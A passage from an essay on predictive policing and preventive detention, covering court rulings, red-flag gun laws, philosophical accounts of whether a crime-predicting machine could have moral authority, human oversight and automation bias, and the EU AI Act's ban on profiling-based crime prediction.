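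The British legal scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner also defend the presumption of harmlessness in *Preventive Justice* (2014), and would let the state detain people despite it only in exceptional cases, with strict safeguards. Zedner's earlier paper, *Pre-crime and Post-criminology?* (2007), describes a shift that she thought was eroding this presumption, from a *post-crime* society, in which the authorities respond to wrongs by investigating, trying and punishing people, to a *pre-crime* society, which tries to forestall wrongs through surveillance and the calculation of risk. She took the term "pre-crime" from Philip K. Dick's fiction but applied it to real policies. Her concept covers judgements about individuals and also the surveillance of whole places and populations in which nobody is yet a suspect.

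To prevent wrongdoing, English magistrates have long been able to make people promise to keep the peace, under threat of losing money or going to jail. But as *Preventive Confinement* notes, an English judge insisted in 1952 that this power required proof of "something actually done", which a prediction alone could not provide.

The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso doubt that anyone deserves punishment. Pereboom's *Crime, Protection, and Compassion* (2021) challenges *basic* desert, the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer simply because they knowingly did wrong. He and Caruso instead compare dangerous offenders to people with infectious diseases. The state may quarantine a carrier who has done nothing wrong, as long as it treats him decently and restricts him no more than safety requires. *Criminal Justice As Social Justice*, a review of Caruso's book, describes the model as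 non-punitive and based on the right of self-defence.

If a carrier's innocence doesn't protect him from quarantine, Cole's lack of a criminal record may not protect him either. Caruso takes up this worry in *Preemptive Incapacitation, Victim's Rights, Desert, and Respect for Persons*. Defenders of the model can say that predictions of crime are too unreliable and that watching everyone would itself do great harm. Those are good reasons now, but they weaken as the machines improve. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many governments confined people who had merely been near an infected person, most of whom were not infected. The public largely accepted this, partly because it lasted days and nobody was accused of anything. A quarantine for suspected murderers would last much longer and would amount to an accusation.

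### Court rulings on preventive detention

In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court considered a law that let judges hold defendants before trial if no conditions of release would keep other people safe. Anthony Salerno, an alleged Mafia boss facing racketeering charges, argued that this punished him for crimes he had not committed. The Court upheld the law by six votes to three. It classed the detention as regulation rather than punishment, and noted that the law covered only serious charges and required prosecutors to prove danger by clear and convincing evidence at a hearing.

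*Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997) concerned Leroy Hendricks, who had abused children over several decades and was about to finish his sentence. Kansas confined him under a new law for sexual offenders with a "mental abnormality" that made further offences likely. As Corrado notes, Hendricks freely admitted that he could not control his behaviour. The Court upheld the law by five votes to four. Because it considered the confinement civil, it found that the law did not punish him twice for the same crimes or punish him retrospectively. In *Kansas v. Crane* (2002) it added that the state must prove serious difficulty in controlling behaviour, which separates the people it may confine from ordinary criminals.

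In *M v. Germany* (2009), by contrast, the European Court of Human Rights treated preventive detention as a punishment, although Germany classed it as prevention. In 1986 a German court had sentenced M to five years for attempted murder and robbery, with preventive detention to follow. The law then capped such detention at ten years, but in 1998 parliament removed the cap, even for people already detained, and the authorities kept M past his ten years. The European court found that he was living in a prison under conditions much like those of other long-term prisoners, and held that the state could not extend the penalty retrospectively. It also held that the detention breached his right to liberty, because the original conviction did not cover the extra years and the offences he might commit were not specific enough to justify holding him. In *Ilnseher v. Germany* (2018), the court accepted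 Germany's reformed system for a man with a mental disorder, who received treatment in a separate centre.

All these men had at least faced a criminal charge, so none of the rulings would let a government detain someone merely because a machine had flagged him. But *M* gives a useful test for any government that says it is only preventing crime, which is whether the detainee's daily life differs from a prisoner's. If it doesn't, calling the detention preventive makes little difference to him.

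### Detaining or visiting a thousand people

Suppose, using invented figures, that a machine flags 1,000 people, one of whom will kill somebody within a year. Its predictive value is 0.1 per cent, roughly what the national search achieved. The victim would otherwise live another 40 years. The government can detain all 1,000 for the year, which is certain to prevent the killing permanently, or send someone to spend a day with each of them, which has a one-in-five chance of doing the same. Neither policy causes any deaths.

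| | Detain everyone for a year | Visit everyone for a day |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty lost | 1,000 years | 2.7 years |
| Expected years of life saved | 40 | 8 |
| Liberty lost for each year of life saved | 25 years | About 4 months |

Detention saves five times as much life, but it takes away about 31 years of liberty for each of the 32 extra years of life it saves. Even someone who cares only about totals should reject it, unless a year in detention is no worse than losing two weeks of life. Most people would surely give up more than two weeks of life to avoid a year locked up.

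The case for the visits depends partly on assuming they are harmless. They save one life per 5,000 visits, so one additional death per 5,000 would cancel the benefit. Robert McDaniel's account of what followed his visit in Chicago shows that this risk is plausible. A voluntary offer, such as the work and therapy in READI Chicago, would be even easier to justify because people can refuse it.

The assumption about accuracy matters even more. If 100 of the 1,000 detainees were going to kill, detention would save 4,000 years of life and take away 1,000 years of liberty. Someone who compared only these totals would probably approve, even though 900 of the detainees were not going to kill anyone.

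Many philosophers deny that such totals settle what the state may do to those 900 people. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that utilitarianism ignores the differences between persons, treating losses to some and gains to others as if they fell within one life. A harmless detainee loses a year, and saving someone else does not give it back to him. But refusing to add up losses is not enough to protect him, because a victim stands to lose 40 years and each detainee only one, so the victim has the stronger complaint even when we compare people one at a time.

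The detainee's protection has to come from his rights. He poses no threat, so he is not liable to be detained, and the state can defend detaining him only as the lesser evil. That defence requires the good achieved to be much greater than the harm done, and the state usually still owes him compensation. A day's visit could meet this standard even when only one person in 1,000 is dangerous. Detaining 1,000 people to save one life clearly fails it. Detaining them to save 100 is a harder case. A defender of rights who allows lesser-evil justifications might have to accept it, though with short terms, decent conditions and generous compensation. Others would reject it because they think the state may not lock up a responsible person who has done nothing to lose his liberty, however many lives are at stake.

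### Taking the gun away

More than 20 American states have red-flag laws, which let a court take away someone's guns without detaining him. The police, and in many states relatives, can ask a judge for an order if someone seems likely to hurt himself or others. The judge can issue a short order at once. The owner then gets a hearing, usually within a few weeks, before the judge can issue a longer order, which commonly lasts up to a year. In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a related federal law, holding that the state may temporarily disarm someone found by a court to be a credible threat to another person's safety.

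The evidence is strongest for suicide. Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues (2017) studied 762 gun removals in Connecticut between 1999 and 2013. They matched the people whose guns were removed to death records and counted suicides, most of which did not involve guns. Because suicide attempts with guns are far more often fatal than most other kinds, they could estimate how many more people would have died had they kept their guns. They concluded that the law prevented about one suicide for every 10 to 20 removals. In 2024, Swanson and colleagues applied similar methods to 4,583 people in four states and estimated one suicide prevented for every 17 orders. Neither study had a control group, so both figures depend on assumptions about which methods people would have chosen.

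Aaron Kivisto and Peter Phalen (2018) instead compared Connecticut and Indiana each with a weighted mix of states without such laws. Gun suicides in Indiana were 7.5 per cent lower than expected over the ten years after its law began. In Connecticut, they were 1.6 per cent lower at first, and 13.7 per cent lower after the police began using the law more often in 2007. But in Connecticut, unlike Indiana, a rise in suicides by other means offset the fall.

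The evidence on homicide is much thinner. Garen Wintemute and colleagues (2019) described 21 Californian cases in which courts issued orders after someone had threatened or seemed to be planning a mass shooting. None of the 21 went on to carry one out, but most people who make such threats never do, and without a comparison group nobody can tell whether the orders made the difference. April Zeoli and colleagues (2022) found that about 10 per cent of 6,787 petitions in six states concerned threats to kill at least three people. Their study describes how people use the laws but doesn't test whether the laws work. Veronica Pear and colleagues (2022) compared San Diego County, which used the orders unusually often, with a synthetic comparison county and found no measurable fall in gun assaults or in self-harm with guns. However, a few hundred orders in a county of over three million people might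 save some lives without visibly changing the totals.

Base rates would lead us to expect this difference between suicide and homicide. Suicide is common among people who receive these orders, so removing guns from a modest number of them can prevent some deaths. Very few of them would have killed anyone else, and someone set on killing can use a knife or an unregistered gun, as Greco surely would. An order might have taken away Cole's rifle on Wednesday, but someone would first have had to know enough to request the order.

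A mistaken order to remove someone's guns does less damage than mistaken detention, since the owner stays at home and usually gets the guns back. But serving the order can be deadly. In November 2018, police in Maryland went to Gary Willis's house shortly after five in the morning to serve one. He answered the door holding a gun, and the officers shot and killed him after a struggle over it. Someone has to collect the guns, so the time and manner of the visit need as much care as the prediction behind the order.

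## Could a machine have the moral authority to judge?

The officers who went to Gary Willis's house had a court order to take his guns. People can argue about whether anyone should have issued it, but hardly anyone questions the authority of courts to issue such orders. If a machine had issued it, many people would question the machine's authority, and a good record of predictions might not satisfy them.

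A machine has **reliability** if it has a record of judging correctly. It has **legal power** if a rule gives its decisions legal effect. According to *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), a paper on generative AI and law-making, authority in law always depends on a norm of a particular legal system. A machine has **moral authority** if its standing gives the people it judges a reason to accept its judgement besides the likelihood that the judgement is correct.

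A traffic light has legal power, since drivers must stop at red even when the crossroads is empty. Any moral authority it has comes from the officials who put it there and the legislature that told drivers to obey. A parliament could give a watchbird legal power too, by making it an offence to resist one. But such a law wouldn't answer Gelsen's objection that nobody should hand such decisions to a machine, because parliaments can pass laws they have no moral right to pass.

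### Would obeying the machine help the person it accuses?

The most influential modern account of authority is Joseph Raz's "service conception". It addresses what Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, calls the problem of justifying "subjecting one's will to that of another". Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

1. **Normal justification.** The person would act more in line with the reasons she already has if she tried to follow the authority's orders than if she didn't.
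2. **Independence.** It matters more that she gets this decision right than that she makes it for herself.
3. **Dependence.** The orders come from the authority's own attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to her.

If an authority meets the conditions, its order *pre-empts* the person's own reasons, which means the order replaces them instead of being weighed against them. An order may replace only some of those reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manager's instructions override an employee's view about which task would be more efficient, but perhaps not the employee's view that a task is dangerous.

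Suppose a very accurate machine speaks to Cole in his parked car and orders him to go home. Cole has a conclusive reason not to kill Marsh, and he would act on it better by obeying, so the order easily meets the first two conditions. But the same order shouted by a passer-by would meet them too. Cole already had a duty not to shoot, and the order adds nothing to it. The machine needs authority only when it demands something Cole did not already have a duty to do, such as spend a night in a cell.

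| Person | Order | Would obeying help them act on reasons they already have? |
|---|---|---|
| Marsh | Stay indoors tonight | Yes, because he wants to live and the machine knows more than he does |
| Police officer | Check the car outside Marsh's house | Usually, because preventing killings is her job |
| Cole | Put down the rifle | Yes, but so would the same order from anyone |
| Cole | Spend a year in a cell | Doubtful, if giving up the rifle would be enough |
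| Harmless person | Answer some questions | Perhaps, as a fair share of the cost of protecting everyone |
| Harmless person | Spend a year in a cell | No |

By Raz's test, the machine has the most authority over the people it protects and the least over those it wrongly accuses. In a national search, nearly all of its accusations would be wrong.

Raz also wrote that an authority's legitimacy "must be knowable to its subjects". A harmless woman whom the machine flags will find it hard to know that the machine is legitimate. She knows better than anyone that she has no plan to kill, so the flag looks to her like proof that the machine makes mistakes. Kirby thinks Raz must choose, because he needs the requirement if obeying an authority is to be a way of using one's own judgement, but has to drop it if a government may act on true beliefs about what is good for citizens who reject those beliefs.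 Placani's *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* criticises the requirement directly. Without it, though, a machine could bind people who had no means of telling it from a fraud.

*The Death of the Legal Author* includes two more of Raz's conditions. Anything that claims authority must be able to communicate its directives, and people must be able to identify them without weighing the reasons for themselves. A watchbird meets neither condition, since a farmer learns that he may no longer plough only when one knocks him off his tractor, whereas a language model could at least tell him beforehand.

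Some philosophers think this is the wrong test. Darwall (2011) argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that it offers the wrong kind of reasons for authority. Suppose your neighbour understands money far better than you do. You would be wise to follow his instructions, but he has no right to give you any and no grounds for complaint if you ignore them. This argument seems right, and it applies equally to an accurate machine.

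### Should an officer defer to it?

The police who act on a flag face a different question, about what to believe. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) considers a view he calls AI Preemptionism, on which the output of a sufficiently reliable system should replace the user's own reasons. The argument for this view is that if a system has a better track record than you do, you will be right more often by adopting its answer than by overruling it whenever you feel like it.

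Lange prefers to treat the output as one strong reason among others, because these systems are opaque and give few signs of when they have gone wrong. Suppose the officer sent to the car outside Marsh's house recognises the driver as Marsh's brother-in-law, who takes him fishing every Friday. If the flag replaced her own reasons, she would have to ignore what she knows. Lange's view lets her use that knowledge, but it also allows her prejudices to influence her decision, and avoiding such prejudices is presumably why many people wanted a machine.

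*Against Deference to Authority* reaches a similar conclusion about states. It argues that people would probably get better results by obeying orders out of habit, except when something is clearly wrong, than by treating orders as excluding their own reasons. A surgeon with this habit would usually stop operating when an official ordered it, but not if stopping would kill the patient.

### Authority from fair procedures

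*Public Conception of Political Authority* sorts the main justifications of political authority into three: reason, consent and fair procedure. Raz's belongs to the first.

Consent does little to give the machine moral authority. A government could say that people who stay in the country have accepted its watchbirds, but David Hume answered this kind of argument in the eighteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his comparison with a man carried onto a ship against his will. The man stays on board because the alternative is a stormy sea, and nobody would take that as agreement to obey the captain.

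On the democratic view, legitimacy depends mainly on procedure. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, argues that Raz's test does not capture what makes a democratic government legitimate. A machine that set tax rates more wisely than any parliament might well pass the test, but many people would deny its right to tax them because they had no say in its decisions and could not vote it out. By contrast, a voter on the losing side of an election has a reason to accept the new law even if she thinks it slightly worse than the old one, because her vote counted as much as anyone else's.

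A fair procedure lets an accused person hear the accusation, answer it before an independent judge, get reasons and appeal. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that people need explanations to establish that the right body made a decision in the right way, because showing that the decision was substantively justified does not establish this. Patients accept medical software that nobody can explain, but Lazar argues that this case is different because trials can measure how well the software works and doctors usually want what their patients want. Neither is true of a tool that advises a judge to detain a defendant, because nobody will ever learn what that defendant would have done if released, and the two sides' interests conflict.

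Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that many writers ask whether automated decisions are fair, but few ask why the people in control are entitled to make them. They also warn against confusing legitimacy with public acceptance. The watchbirds were popular at first, when violent crime was falling.

A defender of machines can argue that voters might choose one, which would be better than a company installing it unasked. But a vote would give the system the legislature's backing without giving the accused person a hearing. Most of the objections would weaken if parliament defined the forbidden conduct, courts heard appeals and officials could switch the machine off. People would then hold the authority, and the machine would be much more like the traffic light.

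### Blaming and classifying

In *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture published in 1962, the philosopher P. F. Strawson observed that someone who treads on your hand by accident may hurt you as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but you resent only the second person. He called resentment, gratitude, indignation and guilt *reactive attitudes*, and thought they express a demand for a degree of goodwill. The alternative is the *objective attitude*, in which you see a person as somebody to manage, treat or train. Anyone can take that attitude for a while, but Strawson doubted that people could live together with only that attitude.

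A program that gives Cole a culpability score of 0.9 has classified him and, at best, predicted how severely people would blame him. It has not itself demanded anything of him. This doesn't mean that a program would need feelings to judge. We want magistrates to set their feelings aside, and one who is bored by her tenth burglary case of the week can still condemn the burglar, because she holds office in an institution that represents people who do care about burglary.

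In *Trials and Punishments* (1986) and *Answering for Crime* (2007), Antony Duff argues that a trial calls a defendant to answer to fellow citizens for a wrong. That would explain why courts do not try people who are too ill to understand the charge, even if the evidence is overwhelming. If a trial existed only to reach an accurate verdict, their illness would hardly matter.

A current language model could put a charge to Cole, listen to his reply and change its assessment if he showed that the rifle was for hunting deer. This is a large advance on a watchbird, so "machines can't listen" is no longer a good objection. But on Duff's account, it also matters whom Cole is answering to. A stranger who demands that you explain your marriage isn't entitled to a reply, however well he would understand it. If the state used a model to question Cole, he would still be answering to his fellow citizens,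 and the model would only be conducting the questioning on their behalf.

Duff also holds that a court must itself be answerable, and that a state may lose its standing to judge someone it has treated badly enough. It is unclear what it would mean for a machine to answer for its treatment of Cole. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes about whom to attack, so engineers should build them to respond appropriately when people blame them. Software that corrected itself after a reprimand would be useful, but it would have been held to account, rather than only repaired, only if something mattered to it. There is no agreed test for that.

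### Does it matter why the machine acts?

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) offers two arguments against autonomous weapons that would also apply to an armed watchbird.

One argument against giving a machine this authority is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, so a machine that runs on rules can't reproduce it. Sheckley's five conditions could illustrate this. The argument has lost some force since 2015, because language models learn from examples rather than written-out rules and often handle exceptions well. Purves and colleagues make the deeper claim that judgement requires abilities such as moral imagination or moral experience, which robots cannot have even in principle. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, note a similar common worry that robots will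 lack empathy. But if the aim is only to get the right answers, researchers can test whether a machine gets them without these abilities. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine must make its own moral judgements if it is to be both generally intelligent and good.

The other argument is that even a machine that decided perfectly could not decide for the right reasons. Purves and colleagues describe a racist who joins the army in a just war. He obeys every rule about whom he may kill, but he kills out of hatred. Although each killing is permissible, most people would feel that something is wrong with his conduct and would prefer to send a different soldier. Purves and colleagues think a machine's decisions are also deficient in at least this respect, because it acts for no moral reasons at all.

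The example works because the soldier has a vile reason, which is worse than having none. Nobody objects that a fire sprinkler saves lives without caring about anyone. Purves and colleagues could fairly reply that a sprinkler doesn't choose whom to kill. But they claim only that the machine's choice is worse in one way, which seems minor compared with Marsh's life if no human could reach him in time.

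The machine's reasons matter far more if it is supposed to condemn Cole as well as stop him. Condemning someone means holding something against him. If the machine reached its verdict from a pattern that included Cole's shoe size, it would not be holding his plan against him, even if he was guilty of making it.

### Better decisions than judges make

People who care mainly about results can point out that human judges are erratic and that their mistakes put people in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, provides the best-known evidence for this. The researchers used the records of about 758,000 defendants who were arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 and had received a pretrial ruling from a judge. New York's judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the researchers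 trained a program to predict that from the defendant's charge, criminal record and age, but not race.

They could not simply compare the program's choices with the judges', because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back. One of their solutions used the fact that courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and that some judges released many more people than others:

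1. Take the defendants whom the lenient judges released. The outcome is known for all of them.
2. Let the program jail the riskiest of these, until it has jailed as large a share of defendants as a stricter judge would.
3. Compare how many of the remaining defendants missed court with how many of the stricter judge's did.

In a fuller simulation, the program could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no more missed dates. It could also have reduced the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail while doing this. The judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1 per cent of defendants, and more than half of those released failed to return. A second program, trained only to imitate the judges' decisions, also did better than the judges, which suggests that much of the problem was inconsistency from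 one case to the next.

This is a serious argument. A man jailed because of a judge's inconsistency has a complaint too, and knowing that a human being put him there won't console him. Anyone who rejects the program out of respect for human judgement should be willing to tell him why that respect matters more than his liberty.

But these results come from old records, not from courts that used the program. Starting in 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that releases rose only slightly, judges drifted back to their old habits, and missed court dates and offences before trial increased. Judges may also have had other aims, such as keeping a defendant from losing his job, and Kleinberg and colleagues spend much of their paper on that possibility.

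Murder is also much harder to predict than a missed court date because it is far rarer. About 15 per cent of the released defendants in New York missed court, while roughly one adult in 100,000 kills someone in a year. Everybody in the study had already been arrested and charged, with a lawyer to represent them and a trial to come, and the program's task did not include judging whether anyone deserved blame.

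Consistency is valuable only up to a point, because a program that treats similar people alike repeats any mistake it makes about one of them with all the others. Someone assigned a harsh human judge can at least hope for a different judge on appeal.

### What kind of ethical agent would it be?

James Moor (2006) divided machines into four kinds in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics*:

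- **Ethical-impact agents** affect people's lives for good or ill. Moor's example was the robot jockeys that replaced enslaved boys in camel races in Qatar.
- **Implicit ethical agents** behave well because their designers built safety or honesty into them, as with an autopilot or a cash machine that counts out the right money.
- **Explicit ethical agents** represent moral considerations and reason about them.
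- **Full ethical agents** have what we usually think adults have, including consciousness, intentions and free will, and can justify what they do.

A watchbird reasons from a definition of murder, so it is an explicit agent, though a bad one. A gun that will not fire at a human being would be an implicit agent. Nobody would ask whether the gun had moral authority, because its designers had made the judgement beforehand.

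In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins (2019) examined the reasons researchers give for building machines that reason morally and found none convincing. They argued, for example, that preventing harm requires safe machines, but a machine can be safe without any moral reasoning. People who hope machines will reason better than humans assume that somebody can tell what better moral reasoning is. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins wanted companies to stop selling such machines until somebody produced a good justification.

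Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan (2021) replied in *Making Moral Machines* that some machines will face moral choices that no designer foresaw. A machine for preventing murder seems to be one of them. Its designers can make it safe around surgeons only if they think of surgeons, and the designers in Sheckley's story did not. That could be a reason to give the machine moral reasoning or a much narrower job. The narrower job looks like the better choice, since a device that responded only to people aiming guns would rarely interfere with surgeons.

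Whoever builds an explicit agent also has to choose its morality. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 100 of whom would otherwise kill, a machine that compared totals might lock everyone up, while one that gave priority to individual rights might release them all. In *Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines*, Kyle Bogosian (2017) suggests that machines should divide their confidence between several moral theories instead of following one. In a simple version, the machine multiplies each theory's score for an action by its confidence in that theory, then adds up the results.

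Suppose the machine gives the totals theory a weight of 0.6 and the rights theory 0.4. If detention scores +10 on the totals theory and −30 on the rights theory, the sum is 6 − 12 = −6, and everyone goes free. If it scores only −10 on the rights theory, the sum is 6 − 4 = +2, and all 1,000 go to prison. The theories have no common unit, so no fact determines whether −30 or −10 is right. Bogosian's approach could make the machine less fanatical, but somebody still has to choose the numbers and would need the authority to do so.

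### Who answers for a wrongful death?

Andreas Matthias (2004) introduced the term *responsibility gap* in a paper of that name. He argued that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that the makers of a machine that keeps learning can no longer control or predict what it does. So if the machine hurts someone, it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow considered who could be blamed for deaths caused by weapons that choose their own targets. The programmers may have warned that the machine was unpredictable, the commanding officer did not choose its target, and nobody can punish the machine, since it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

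The argument gives too little attention to the officer's responsibility. If she sends out a machine knowing that it will sometimes kill the wrong person, she may not be guilty of murder, but she is responsible for taking that risk, and so are the officials who bought the machine. Matthias's point is more persuasive when a machine does something no reasonable person would have expected, which may have been the case when the watchbirds began protecting cars.

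In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher argued that even if an insurer compensates a dead man's family, the family will probably also want somebody to blame, and there may be nobody who deserves it. He worried that people would then pick a scapegoat or lose faith in the law. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argued that such gaps in responsibility are sometimes welcome, because they spare people the burden of choices in which every option does serious wrong.

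Leaving the decision to a machine may be a kindness to an official who has to share out too few hospital beds. It is harder to accept when the machine has accused someone, because the accused can ask for an explanation, and sparing the official would leave the accused worse off.

### Does a human reviewer solve the problem?

The usual remedy is to let the machine advise and have a person decide. This places responsibility with a person, where it belongs, but it works only if that person exercises their own judgment.

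In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Students with only the gauges responded correctly to 97 per cent of certain events. Other students also had an automated aid, which they knew was not perfect. When the aid failed to mention those events, they responded to only 59 per cent. When it gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges showed that it was wrong. Students in a laboratory have little at stake, but the police officers who leave 95 per cent of VioGén's ratings unchanged may be deferring to the system in a similar way.

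Some evidence points the other way. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied staff who screened calls about child neglect and abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault had made their software display some wrong scores. The staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation in those cases, although nobody had told them about the fault. The information they had from the calls probably explains much of the difference. A reviewer who has only the machine's data lacks this advantage.

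Reviewers would also have to deal with a large number of false alarms. On the earlier figures, a machine that searched England and Wales would flag 494 future killers and about 510,000 harmless people. Suppose reviewers did remarkably well, keeping 90 per cent of the killers on the list and clearing 95 per cent of the others. The list would still contain about 25,500 harmless people and 445 killers, or one killer for every 58 names. At an hour per case, the work would occupy about 320 people for a year. Reviewers would also have an incentive to leave harmless people on the list, because a reviewer who clears a man who later kills will probably see her name in the newspapers, while one who sends a harmless man to the police may never learn of her mistake.

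In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools and blame staff when things go wrong. He wanted agencies to show, before adopting a tool, that it is suitable and that oversight of it works. This is sensible, since an agency can test its reviewers by adding known errors to the cases they review.

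Even a good reviewer gives a judgment authority only if she holds a suitable office. OpenAI's reviewers are human, but no public body appointed them, and the people they report cannot question them.

### What European law forbids

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited selling, putting into service or using AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a criminal offence *solely* by profiling them or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their behaviour, health or movements. The article exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a criminal activity, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity.

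The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that the ban's purpose is to have people judged on what they have actually done. The article does not make the ban depend on the predictions being wrong, so it would forbid an accurate profile as well. In that respect, the ban resembles Gelsen's objection more than a complaint about error rates.

The Commission gives examples on both sides of the line:

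| Use | Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Predicting terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status | Prohibited |
| Scoring children for future violence partly because of a sibling's or friend's score | Likely to be prohibited |
| Spotting suspicious behaviour in a crowd, with a meaningful human review before anyone acts | Allowed |
| Helping to investigate two robbery suspects who have discussed buying arms in online chat groups | Allowed |
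| Helping a judge to decide on detention before trial | Allowed |
| Predicting which streets will have more burglaries | Allowed, unless the system uses the result to profile a person |

The ban would therefore stop a national search based on age and neighbourhood, but probably not an investigation of Cole that began with his written plan. It is less clear whether the ban would stop a list like Chicago's. Arrests are verifiable facts, but they concern old offences, and the list covered people nobody suspected of planning a new one.

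The word "solely" could have made the ban easy to avoid, because a police force could add one trivial fact to a profile. The Commission's guidelines respond that any other elements must be "real, substantial and meaningful". But the guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*.

The ban applies to private companies mainly when they act for the police, exercise public powers, or have a legal duty to assess the risk that people will commit particular crimes. It doesn't cover a company that profiles customers in its ordinary business to protect its own interests. So a law that required AI companies to assess their users for murderous intent could bring them under the ban, though they would probably comply if they used human reviewers who relied on what a user had written. The ban doesn't cover administrative offences, and it rarely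 covers predictions about companies.

Article 2(3) also exempts systems used exclusively for national security. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the guidelines don't explain where national security ends and law enforcement begins. This ambiguity matters a good deal for terrorism, though a system used for both purposes must comply.

The Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system" includes a machine that infers *intentions* from biometric data, such as physiological signs. But the ban on inferring emotions applies only in workplaces and schools, so it wouldn't cover airport sensors like Homeland Security's or a watchbird over a street. Article 5(1)(d) might cover them, depending on whether measuring a racing heart counts as profiling, but none of the Commission's examples under that article involves such a sensor.

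The EU amended the Act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the wording of the ban in Article 5(1)(d) stayed the same. The new prohibitions concern sexual images made without consent and child abuse material. The amendment does affect crime prediction by delaying the rules for high-risk systems, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the deadlines have moved to 2027 and 2028. Tools that escape the ban because they support a human assessment generally count as high-risk when the police use them. Under the delayed rules, the people overseeing these tools must have the training, competence and authority to disagree with them. Until then, the Act lets a police force rely on a human assessment without meeting those detailed requirements, although other European and national laws still apply.

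A Dutch case suggests that this delay could matter. The Dutch probation service used the OxRec tool about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. The Commission's guidelines cite a study of OxRec beside a passage on the opportunities such systems offer the police. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that an investigation later found that OxRec misjudged risk in a quarter of cases and relied on outdated data, and that the justice ministry told the service to adjust it or stop using it. Probation officers had always been free to disagree with the tool's estimates. About a year after the bans began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no regulator had announced any action to enforce them.
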